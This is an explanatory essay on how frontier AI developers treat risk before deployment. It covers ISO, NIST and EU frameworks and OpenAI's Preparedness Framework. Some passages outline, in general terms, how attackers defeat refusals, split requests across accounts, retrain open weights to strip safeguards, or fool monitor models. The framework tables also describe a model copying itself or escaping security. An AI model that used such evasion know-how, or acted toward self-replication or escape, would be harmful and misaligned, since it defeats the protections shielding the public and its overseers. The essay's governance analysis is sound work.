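# Risk treatment and residual risk in decisions to deploy frontier AI models

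## The decision to deploy and the terms it uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to decide whether to release each one, to whom, and with what protections. The harms that matter most in this decision are rare and very large, such as a cyberattack on critical systems or a biological attack prepared with a model's help. Much of the vocabulary used in these decisions comes from older industries, including medical devices and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to show that a product is safe enough before anyone uses it.

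Developers differ in the details, but the reasoning usually runs through six steps:

1. Identify a way in which the model could cause severe harm.
2. Assess the inherent risk, which is the risk the model would pose without the safeguards under consideration.
3. Choose treatments, meaning whatever the developer will do about the risk. A measure that reduces the risk is a safeguard.
4. Assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
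5. Compare the residual risk with an acceptance criterion, a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable that the developer sets in advance.
6. Decide whether to deploy the model, and how.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out an official version of this sequence. It is part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI that the Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. It gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code compares the risk with its criterion as soon as it has analysed the risk. Only if the risk doesn't meet the criterion does the company add safeguards and assess the risk again. The company can therefore skip these later steps for a model too weak to do much damage.

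### A novice and a biological weapon

The first step is to describe a route from the model to the harm that is specific enough to test. For example, a person with a little laboratory training might want to spread a known pathogen. Books and search engines give this person scattered facts, but a capable model might answer one question after another and explain why an experiment failed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, turns the scenario into a capability threshold, a level of capability at which the developer must apply stated safeguards or stop. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The model's uplift is how much more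 that person can do with the model.

Other companies set their thresholds differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. Anthropic's policy at the time referred to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, while the technology company G42 referred to someone with only an introductory background in biology. Google DeepMind defined its threshold by additional expected harm at a severe scale, which is closer to a statement about risk than the other two.

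To assess the inherent risk, testers need to know what the model can do when it does not refuse. They often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Its questions cover five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The company also tests whether the model can use tools itself, for instance to order precursor materials online. To work out what the results mean outside the test, the developer then has to judge how many people would try to make such a weapon, how far they would get with the model's help, and what else would stop them.

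"Inherent" is relative here, because the test excludes only the refusals and filters that the developer is about to evaluate. If the developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, even the helpful-only version will contain less of that knowledge, and the gap counts as part of the model.

The developer next decides how to treat the risk. International standards list options from avoiding a risk altogether to accepting it, but AI developers mostly try to reduce it. For the novice, the developer might train the model to refuse, add a classifier (a separate model that flags dangerous exchanges), close the accounts of people who keep trying, or limit access to the most sensitive biology to vetted researchers. OpenAI ties such measures to claims that evidence could support or undermine. One claim is that malicious users cannot get the capability out of the model. Another is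 that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, and a third is that the people who have access will not misuse it. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and how effective it must be.

The developer then asks the original question again with the safeguards switched on. The novice now has to find wording that defeats the refusals, evade the monitors, and start again after a ban. Most would presumably give up, but a few might not. Some residual risk will always remain, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that developers in some industries use to justify a claim of safety. A "risk owner", the person or body that answers for the risk, must either accept what is left or spend more on reducing it.

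OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the final decision. The judgement depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published policies, makes the general point that without defined tolerances it can be unclear how much residual risk a company is prepared to accept. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model named Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

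### Risk and capability

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Both measures are needed because a very unlikely catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can each deserve attention. Companies that sign the European Commission's code estimate both. They may express the result as a score, a probability distribution, or a matrix that sets a likelihood such as "unlikely" against an impact such as "high". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) caution in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that numerical scores are convenient for comparison but can compress uncertainty and look more precise than the evidence allows.

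Severity also needs a definition, and a company can use more than one, so the same scenario may count under one of its documents but not another. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an event counts as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

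A capability score is narrower. It is the result of a test, such as the share of laboratory troubleshooting questions that a model answers correctly. It doesn't measure who will have access to the model, whether any of them want to hurt people, whether they could obtain a pathogen, or how well the safeguards work. If a developer gives a model to a dozen of its own biologists and later publishes the same model for anyone to download, the score stays the same, but a would-be attacker is more likely to use the model after it is published.

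The score is also an imperfect guide to capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better prompts and better software to wrap around a model. A high score can also overstate capability, because automated tests measure proxies for the dangerous task. OpenAI therefore uses some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but does not treat a high score on them as proof that it has. It looks for further evidence of that, including from expert testers and expensive outside studies.

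Developers often use capability as a proxy for risk when they decide what to accept. Ziosi and colleagues describe reliance on capability thresholds as current best practice among frontier companies, and the European code allows signatories to define their risk tiers by capability, provided that the tiers are measurable. Capability is a practical measure because a developer can test a model before release but cannot count the people who might misuse it. However, a threshold based purely on capability is the same for a small trial and a worldwide launch, so developers have to account for the difference later, when they choose safeguards and assess residual risk.

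### Forms of deployment

Internal deployment means that the developer makes a model available only to its own staff and systems. The newest systems often run inside the company first. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release, and that some researchers suspect the internal rules may be largely absent. OpenAI does have some rules in its 2025 framework. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and a model at the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

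In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected users or withholds selected capabilities from the public. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, with wider access for approved security professionals to follow. Restricting access lowers the likelihood of misuse, because fewer people can try to misuse the model and the developer knows who they are. How much it helps depends on the vetting and on whether customers share their access.

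General deployment opens the model to the public, through an application or through an interface that other companies build into their products. The developer still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can check its monitors, improve a classifier overnight, close an account or switch the model off.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the copies or enforce its safeguards on them. OpenAI therefore tailors its tests to the access it plans to give. If it intends to publish the weights, testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might.

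A change in the form of deployment can reopen the decision. OpenAI calls for a new assessment if a change, such as publishing an existing model's weights or letting customers retrain it, means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The company also varies its protections by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) pairs research with sandboxes (isolated computing environments), internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

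### What the developer can decide

If the residual risk meets the criterion, the developer can release the model, either without conditions or with them. For example, it can limit access to vetted users, disable certain functions, or commit to widening access gradually as monitoring data comes in. In September 2026, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported.

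Sometimes the evidence is too thin for a judgement, and the right outcome is more testing. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for a closer study of the model's capabilities or safeguards. The company did something similar with Astra. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI first concluded that the model might have critical cyber capability, then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before finding that the model did have it.

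A delay postpones release while the developer finishes a safeguard or a test, while a decision not to release keeps the model from outside users altogether. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which of the two has happened. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI chose in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision alone doesn't settle whether a repaired version might follow. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting deployment. Such conditions help only if the company applies them when a launch is at stake, and the policies alone cannot establish whether it will.

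If the assessed risk is unacceptable, the developer can add or strengthen a safeguard and assess the risk again. Under the European code, a signatory restarts from risk identification, which is sensible because a treatment can create new problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of training on human ratings, which reduces harmful answers without eliminating them and can make the model more inclined to flatter its users. The developer might add another kind of safety training to address the remaining harmful answers, and knowingly accept the flattery.

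Acceptance is also provisional. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. In the novice example, such a condition might be a new technique that reliably defeats the refusals, or laboratory software that makes the model much more useful to a beginner. If monitoring shows that the risk has become unacceptable, signatories of the European Commission's code must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering the download, but the copies already made stay in use, so the original decision to release it matters far more.

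This whole sequence is harder to carry out for general-purpose models. Their uses are open-ended, so no list of harmful scenarios is complete. The most severe harms have so few precedents that estimates of their likelihood rely heavily on expert judgement. A model's capabilities can also grow after the assessment, as users find better prompts and connect it to new tools.

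## 2018–2023: Options for treating a risk

Before frontier models existed, standards bodies had drawn up general lists of options for treating a risk. The broadest is in ISO 31000, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for organisations of every kind. The current edition, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), is guidance, and a company cannot be certified for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

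ISO gives seven options for treating a risk:

1. Avoid the risk by not starting, or not continuing, the activity that causes it.
2. Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity.
3. Remove the source of the risk.
4. Change the likelihood.
5. Change the consequences.
6. Share the risk, for example through contracts or insurance.
7. Retain the risk by informed decision.

An organisation can combine these options, and treats the risk again if what remains is unacceptable. If no option reduces the risk enough, ISO advises recording it and keeping it under review. That makes sense for a risk the organisation already faces, such as flooding at a factory on a flood plain. But a developer with an unreleased model can still avoid the risk by not releasing the model.

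The second option, taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity, is on the list because ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. A developer uses this option if it gives vaccine researchers a version of a model that discusses pathogens more freely, accepting more risk to support their research.

For a model developer, the seven options translate roughly as follows.

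| ISO 31000 option | What a developer can do | Effect on a determined attacker | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Not train the model, or not release it | Strong, as long as nobody steals the weights | Publication ends this option |
| Take for an opportunity | Give trusted users more capability | None; safety depends on who gets access | The developer can't narrow access again |
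| Remove the source | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Partial; the attacker can supply the missing knowledge | The gap remains until someone retrains the model |
| Change the likelihood | Train refusals, add classifiers, verify users, limit tools or volume | Varies widely | Attackers can train refusals away and leave out the rest |
| Change the consequences | Prepare incident response, support outside defences | Limits the damage if an attack succeeds | Outside defences still work; closing accounts does not |
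| Share | Buy insurance, divide liability by contract | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Retain | Release the model and record the remaining risk | None | The decision is permanent |

Most of what developers do to treat risk aims to make harm less likely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual methods. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of requests to decline, or by rewarding the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. Classifiers check what users type and what the model writes. When one flags an exchange, the developer can block the answer, end the session or ask a person to review it. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. For models that act on their own, a developer can restrict network access, cap the number of requests, or require human approval before the model runs code.

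Measures that change the consequences are meant to limit the harm from misuse that isn't prevented. A prepared response team may be able to cut an attack short. Developers can also support defences outside the company, such as wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and better protective equipment. These defences work regardless of which model the attacker used.

### Which treatment to try first

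ISO 31000 doesn't rank its options, but *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product safety standards, ranks three ways to reduce risk. The guide, published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as Guide 51, puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. For example, the manufacturer of a paper shredder can make the slot too narrow for a finger, fit a sensor that stops the blades, and print a warning on the lid.

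The order is based on reliability. A narrow slot stays narrow, but a sensor can break or a user can tape over it, and many people never read the warning. ISO/IEC therefore allow guards where safe design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, and do not accept information as a substitute for safe design or guards. The American Society of Safety Professionals applies a longer ranking to the ISO 31000 options in *3 Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks* (2019). Avoiding a risk comes first, followed by eliminating it and then substituting something less dangerous. Engineering controls, warnings, administrative rules and protective equipment reduce the risk that remains.

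For a language model, filtering the training data is the closest thing to safe design. Classifiers and account checks are guards, and a usage policy is information for users. A usage policy that forbids weapons research will do almost nothing to stop someone who wants a weapon.

Refusal training is harder to classify. It changes the model itself, as a design measure does, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that current methods alter surface behaviour and leave the underlying capability intact. Retraining the model on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo refusal training. By the reasoning that ranks design above guards, it counts as a guard.

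Guide 51 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Its examples are children, the elderly and people with disabilities, who might use a product in ways its maker didn't intend. An attacker who spends days searching for wording that defeats a safeguard is a different sort of user. Such attackers, if anything, strengthen the case for safe design, because safeguards will face deliberate attack as well as accidents.

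In practice, AI developers tend to reverse the order. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they rely more on measures applied after deployment than on removing capabilities, because they can implement and assess those measures more reliably. The difficulties with filtering help explain this preference.

### Filtering dangerous training data

A developer can filter its training data by removing documents on subjects such as weapons development before training begins. It can search for particular terms, or use a classifier to find documents that a list of terms would miss. If the filter works, the model never learns the material, so no prompt can extract it.

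Harmful material is hard to filter out because much of it also has beneficial uses. Research on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines but might also help someone modify a virus. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers study the same flaws. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all such content would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. A narrower filter would preserve more of that usefulness but leave more harmful material in place.

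A model can also work out some of what the filter removed. It might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques, each harmless alone, to help with a dangerous synthesis. The user can fill gaps too, by pasting a technical paper into the conversation or retraining the model on the missing material. Either way, the user has to find the right documents and recognise that they are relevant. This probably stops more novices than experts, which is useful when the threat is a novice with a general-purpose assistant.

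Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. This avoids the expense of training a new model from scratch, but training on a small dataset may be enough to restore the removed knowledge, and the model may infer some of it from related knowledge. Another experimental method is to train a specialised model from a larger one, so that it is good at medical diagnosis, for example, but contains little knowledge of biological weapons. The developer would then have to build and maintain several models, and it is unclear how well this prevents users from reconstructing the harmful capability.

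These doubts seem to affect companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, compared the safety frameworks that five developers had published by late 2025. The measures it lists include refusal training, monitoring, input and output filters, trusted users and staged release, but it does not list filtering of training data for any of the five. This is weak evidence about what the companies do, since several of the frameworks give only examples and a company may filter data without mentioning it. It does suggest that the companies were not relying on data filtering to justify their releases.

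The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining filtering with other measures and calls for more research into which harmful outputs filtering can prevent by itself. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence. A filter can make an attacker's work harder, but a developer planning to release a highly capable model would need much stronger evidence to rely on the filter alone.

### The first staged and restricted releases

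OpenAI tried several treatments on its own language models between 2019 and 2023, beginning with delay. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced that it would not release its new model, GPT-2, because of concerns about malicious use. The model could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI instead released a much smaller, less capable version, avoiding the risk of the full model for the time being.

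OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, with time between releases to study the risks and benefits. Six months after the announcement, it had released a version with 774 million parameters and planned to release the full version, with 1,558 million, a few months later. Meanwhile, a terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might misuse the model, and researchers at the University of Texas were studying how well statistical methods could detect its output after it was retrained on specialised data. OpenAI said that this research, and how people used the 774-million version, would affect its later decisions.

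The delay had an obvious weakness because other people could build the same model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full version. Some of those groups also chose a staged release. Two graduate students at Brown University replicated the model in August 2019, although neither had a background in language modelling. By then, withholding GPT-2 could slow down only people who could neither replicate it nor get a copy from someone else.

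OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had already released. This is only mildly reassuring, since those versions had been public for just months and someone who generates propaganda in private leaves little evidence. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. The staged release had given researchers time to study the risks, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn any version if they had found serious problems.

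In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and let customers use the model through an interface. Many of the measures in the table for reducing likelihood depend on the control this gives a developer. One drawback was that outside researchers could no longer download the model and examine it themselves.

In 2023, the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, compared answers from an early version with answers from the version OpenAI launched. The early version helped with dangerous requests that the launched version refused, which was direct evidence that the treatment had changed the model's behaviour. The comparison was much weaker evidence about the residual risk, because selected examples can't establish how often a safeguard fails when someone keeps rewording a request.

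### The NIST framework

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a general framework for AI risk in the same year. Organisations use it voluntarily. Its "Manage" function begins with four outcomes that bear directly on deployment:

- **Manage 1.1:** The organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed.
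- **Manage 1.2:** It prioritises risks for treatment by their impact, their likelihood, and the resources or methods available.
- **Manage 1.3:** It plans and documents responses to the high-priority risks. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept them.
- **Manage 1.4:** It documents the residual risks to end users and to organisations that acquire the system.

"Mitigate" combines three of ISO's options: removing the source, changing the likelihood and changing the consequences. The shorter list is less useful for choosing between measures, because filtering the training data and adding a warning to a website would both count as mitigation. A developer that wanted an order of preference would still have to take it from Guide 51.

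*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, advises that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage those risks sufficiently. However, NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, the organisation has to define a reasonable one itself. Two developers could therefore follow the framework, find the same risk and make opposite decisions.

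NIST's framework also defines residual risk in two ways. The chapter on framing risk defines it as the risk remaining after treatment, which is the usual meaning. Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, the second definition could leave out the part of a risk that remains after mitigation, such as the risk from attackers who still get past a classifier. The usual definition is therefore safer for deployment decisions. NIST is revising the framework and could reconcile the two.

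Some researchers saw the framework as a good starting point for frontier developers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) used the framework to look for gaps in the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made in July 2023. The commitments lacked a pre-deployment review tied to the results of risk assessment, so a company could test a model, find a serious problem, and have no stated obligation to change its launch plans. They were also underdeveloped on monitoring and incident response after deployment.

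### Choosing a treatment

ISO advises organisations to weigh a treatment's benefits against its costs, effort and disadvantages, and warns that a treatment can fail. With a frontier model, the choice of treatment depends heavily on whether the developer can correct a mistake. A developer that restricts access too tightly can relax the restriction a few weeks later, but it can do very little after publishing the weights of a dangerous model. When the evidence is thin, this is a reason to release the model to a small group first and then expand access. The Frontier Model Forum describes expanding access from closely monitored partners to verified commercial customers, then to qualified researchers, and eventually to the public.

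The developer also has to consider who it is trying to stop. A refusal may be enough to stop someone who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity. A determined attacker can get past refusals and some classifiers by disguising the request, or by dividing it into harmless-looking steps and spreading them across several accounts. Human reviewers may be harder to fool in ambiguous cases, but they are slow and can't read everything. Developers can run tests to estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past each safeguard, and the choice of treatment should depend on the results.

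Strong safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users. A model trained to be cautious about biology may refuse an ordinary medical question. Classifiers add computing costs and can slow down answers, and human review may expose private conversations to strangers. Verified access can spare legitimate specialists some of these restrictions if they prove who they are. ISO notes that people may find one treatment more acceptable than another that works equally well, so a developer has some reason to consult the people affected before choosing.

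A developer can run out of time to use some options. It has to filter training data before it trains the model, usually before it knows how dangerous the model will be. It can set up a simple classifier fairly quickly by giving an existing language model written instructions. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, take little compute to run and are relatively quick to retrain. Some companies forecast future risks so that they can start on the slower safeguards early. A company that discovers a dangerous capability a month before launch will probably have to choose between adding guards such as classifiers and delaying the launch.

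Most treatments no longer work after an open-weight release, because they depend on the developer running the model. A business that downloads the weights can add its own classifiers, which may protect against misuse by its customers, but an attacker who downloads them won't add any. Only changes to the model itself remain, and users can try to reverse those by retraining it. OpenAI studied this danger for its own open-weight model in 2025.

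Suppose tests a month before launch show that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. It is too late to filter the training data, and refusals alone would be weak protection. If the developer plans to run the model itself, it could add a classifier for a narrow set of dangerous topics, give vetted biologists separate access, and watch for users who keep trying to get blocked answers. If these measures don't reduce the risk enough, it can delay the launch. If the developer had planned to publish the weights, almost none of these measures would help. It would have to keep the weights private, or train another model on filtered data and test that one.

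The developer in this example would use several safeguards together, as most companies do. Ee and colleagues illustrate the reason with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one of them and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, so a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Having four mechanisms was better than having one, but the same accident disabled three of them, and several safeguards are worth much more if they fail for different reasons. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it uses copies of one model to answer questions and to check the answers, because a prompt that fools the first copy may fool the second.

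### Sharing or accepting a risk that others bear

A developer can share a risk through its contracts. It might agree with a business customer on who pays if something goes wrong, or buy insurance, which ISO gives as an example. If the insurer excludes damage caused by AI or limits the payout, the developer still bears the uncovered loss. A limit matters a great deal for severe harm, which OpenAI defines to include economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If the developer could not pay the difference, much of the loss would fall on the victims or on governments.

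A more basic objection is that neither sharing nor accepting a risk protects the people in danger. A family exposed to an engineered pathogen is no safer because the developer has insurance or because its leadership signed a document accepting the risk. ISO 31000 counts both as treatments because it deals with risks that organisations face, and insurance does reduce a company's loss. NIST recognises that residual risk falls directly on users, or on affected individuals and communities who may never have used the model.

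Frameworks that define risk as harm to people include a narrower set of options. Guide 51's order of preference contains only measures that reduce risk. Ziosi and colleagues use "risk mitigation" instead of ISO's broader "risk treatment" and explicitly exclude transfer and acceptance, because these don't themselves reduce harm.

ISO partly addresses this by asking organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders, who include anyone a decision can affect. It also requires that any decision to retain a risk be informed. ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism advice service, adds that organisations should document the risks they accept and review them periodically, since a change in the threat may call for a different treatment. NIST's supporting guidance has a similar safeguard against hiding risks. According to a summary by EPIC, an American privacy organisation, organisations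 should record accepted and transferred risks as residual risks.

These rules make developers more honest about the decision, but they don't give the people at risk a say. Manage 1.4 covers risks to buyers and users, not to bystanders. Even if the developer published everything, a member of the public who objected could not opt out of the risk of a pandemic.

Sharing can reduce harm indirectly. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that has no classifiers, or a contract might require a business customer to verify its users. In both cases the safeguard produces the reduction, so the developer should count it under likelihood and not again as sharing. Insurance can also pay compensation, which helps someone who has lost property much more than someone who has lost a relative.

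The objection is therefore right about how to calculate residual risk. Buying insurance or signing an acceptance should not change the estimate of harm to the public. Developers still need to be able to accept risk, because every product carries some. ISO/IEC define a tolerable risk as one that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A developer that accepts a risk of mass casualties makes that judgement on behalf of people outside the company, and its willingness to bear the financial loss is not enough to justify it.

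## 2023–2025: Risk scores before and after mitigation

NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. OpenAI set limits for its own models in December 2023, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Under the framework, OpenAI scored each model twice for each kind of catastrophic risk, once before mitigation and once after. The scores determined whether OpenAI could release the model or keep developing it, and how well the company had to protect the model from theft.

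OpenAI used "mitigation" to mean applying safeguards, so its scores before and after mitigation roughly correspond to inherent and residual risk. The company defined catastrophic risk much as it later defined severe harm, but did not specify a number of victims.

### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also planned to keep looking for dangers it had not thought of. In simplified form, the levels were as follows.

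| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Helps only with tasks such as translation | Makes attackers much faster, for example twice as fast at key tasks | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an attack from a detailed plan | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in all software, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
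| CBRN | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or does all the engineering or synthesis itself |
| Persuasion | Matches a low-quality article | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interests |
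| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on instruction | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Does new, open-ended machine-learning work that contributes significantly to improving AI models | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes current security, or does AI research unaided |

The CBRN levels depend largely on who could use the model to cause harm. OpenAI rated help for experts as medium because experts already know a great deal and have reputations to protect. It rated help for someone who has taken one undergraduate biology course as high because far more people have that training. For persuasion, OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce persuasive writing for almost no money, when such writing normally takes skilled people a lot of time.

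OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the document but thought several thresholds were too vague or too high. He saw little difference between helping a biology student and helping anyone, because billions of people could probably get through an introductory course with a model's help. If he is right, a model could move from high to critical risk with very little warning. He also wanted numbers for persuasion, such as how many people a model could persuade of something and under what conditions.

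### How the scores decided a release

To score a model's risk before mitigation, OpenAI planned to test the most dangerous version it knew how to make. Testers would write prompts to bring out a particular capability and would also fine-tune the model (train it further) for the misuse being tested. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled.

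The company would then run the same tests on a version with safeguards, again looking for the worst results it could get. Three rules applied to the scores:

- **Deployment:** OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigation.
- **Further development:** OpenAI could develop a model further only if it scored high or below after mitigation.
- **Security:** If a model scored high or critical before mitigation, OpenAI had to strengthen its security so that nobody could get around the safeguards by stealing the model.

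These rules applied if a model scored badly in even one category or was forecast to reach the level in question.

| Before mitigation | After mitigation | Can OpenAI deploy it? | Can OpenAI develop it further? | Stronger security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Low or medium | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| High | Low or medium | Yes | Yes | Required |
| High | High | No | Yes | Required |
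| Critical | Low or medium | Yes | Yes | Required |
| Critical | High | No | Yes | Required |
| Critical | Critical | No | Only to make it safer | Required |

If a model's risk was rated critical before mitigation, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start a critical-risk task unless explicitly told to. With that evidence and strong enough safeguards, the company could in principle release even such a model.

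OpenAI illustrated the system with a scorecard for an imaginary model. The model scored low for cybersecurity and CBRN both before and after mitigation. For persuasion and autonomy, it scored medium before mitigation and low after. In one autonomy test, the model could buy extra server space with the help of extensive supporting software before mitigation, but failed after it. OpenAI could have deployed this model without the mitigations, because a medium score was already within the limit.

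Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent OpenAI models had reached medium risk for persuasion, which on its own allowed deployment and required no extra security. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It had relied on these limitations to conclude that its models were safe to deploy. The score after mitigation had therefore probably never determined whether OpenAI released a model.

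OpenAI described a hypothetical new model that scored high for persuasion risk. The company would stop moving towards deployment and protect the model from likely thieves, such as foreign disinformation groups. Staff would then add safeguards and keep testing the model with and without them. If the risk with safeguards stayed at medium and outside auditors confirmed the result, OpenAI could release that version.

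### What two scores revealed

Suppose one model scores medium both before and after mitigation, while another drops from critical to medium. If the safeguards fail, the first model's risk is still medium, but the second's is critical. Readers couldn't have seen this difference if OpenAI had published only the post-mitigation scores. The gap between a model's two scores indicates how much its developer is relying on safeguards.

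OpenAI based its security measures on the score before mitigation, because safeguards offer little protection once someone has stolen the weights. The deployment decision depended on the score after mitigation, because ordinary users get the model with its safeguards.

Zvi objected to using the score after mitigation to limit development, because by the time OpenAI found that a model was critical, the company would already have built it. He wanted OpenAI to halt earlier, as soon as further development might make the model critical without safeguards. OpenAI's use of forecasts partly met this concern. In another of its examples, staff predict that a model will become critical for cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops training it until new safeguards are ready. But training can resume once the safeguards are expected to keep the score at high, so OpenAI could still end up with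 a model that was critical without them.

### The problem with repeating the tests

A more basic problem was that training a model to refuse could lower its score after mitigation without removing most of its dangerous knowledge. Suppose an unprotected model correctly answers 80 of 100 test questions about making a pathogen. OpenAI then trains it to refuse, and it refuses 75 of those 80 and answers the other five. The score falls from 80% to 5%, but a user who finds a wording that defeats the refusals could still get many of the 75 answers.

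A capability test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. This makes sense for measuring what someone gets from the model if they ask once and give up, but severe misuse is more likely to come from someone who keeps trying. OpenAI intended to look for the worst case after mitigation, which could include attempts to get past the refusals, but the score would then depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. Zvi doubted that any small team could find everything that internet users would find after release, and argued that the thresholds should allow for this.

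Repeating the tests could also make safeguards look less effective than they were. OpenAI accepted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible mitigation, but this doesn't change how the model answers a test question. Neither does closing the accounts of people who misuse it. A very capable model could keep its high risk score even if only a few vetted scientists could use it.

In April 2025, OpenAI called the approach "flawed" and dropped it, wanting instead to assess each safeguard separately. It also said that reducing risk doesn't generally require reducing capability, which matters for models that do legitimate scientific or security work.

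### The revision of April 2025

The revised framework kept only two levels, High and Critical. High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role. Removing "medium" is a little odd, since it had been the official limit for deployment, but the change fits the company's statement that its models had been safe without safeguards.

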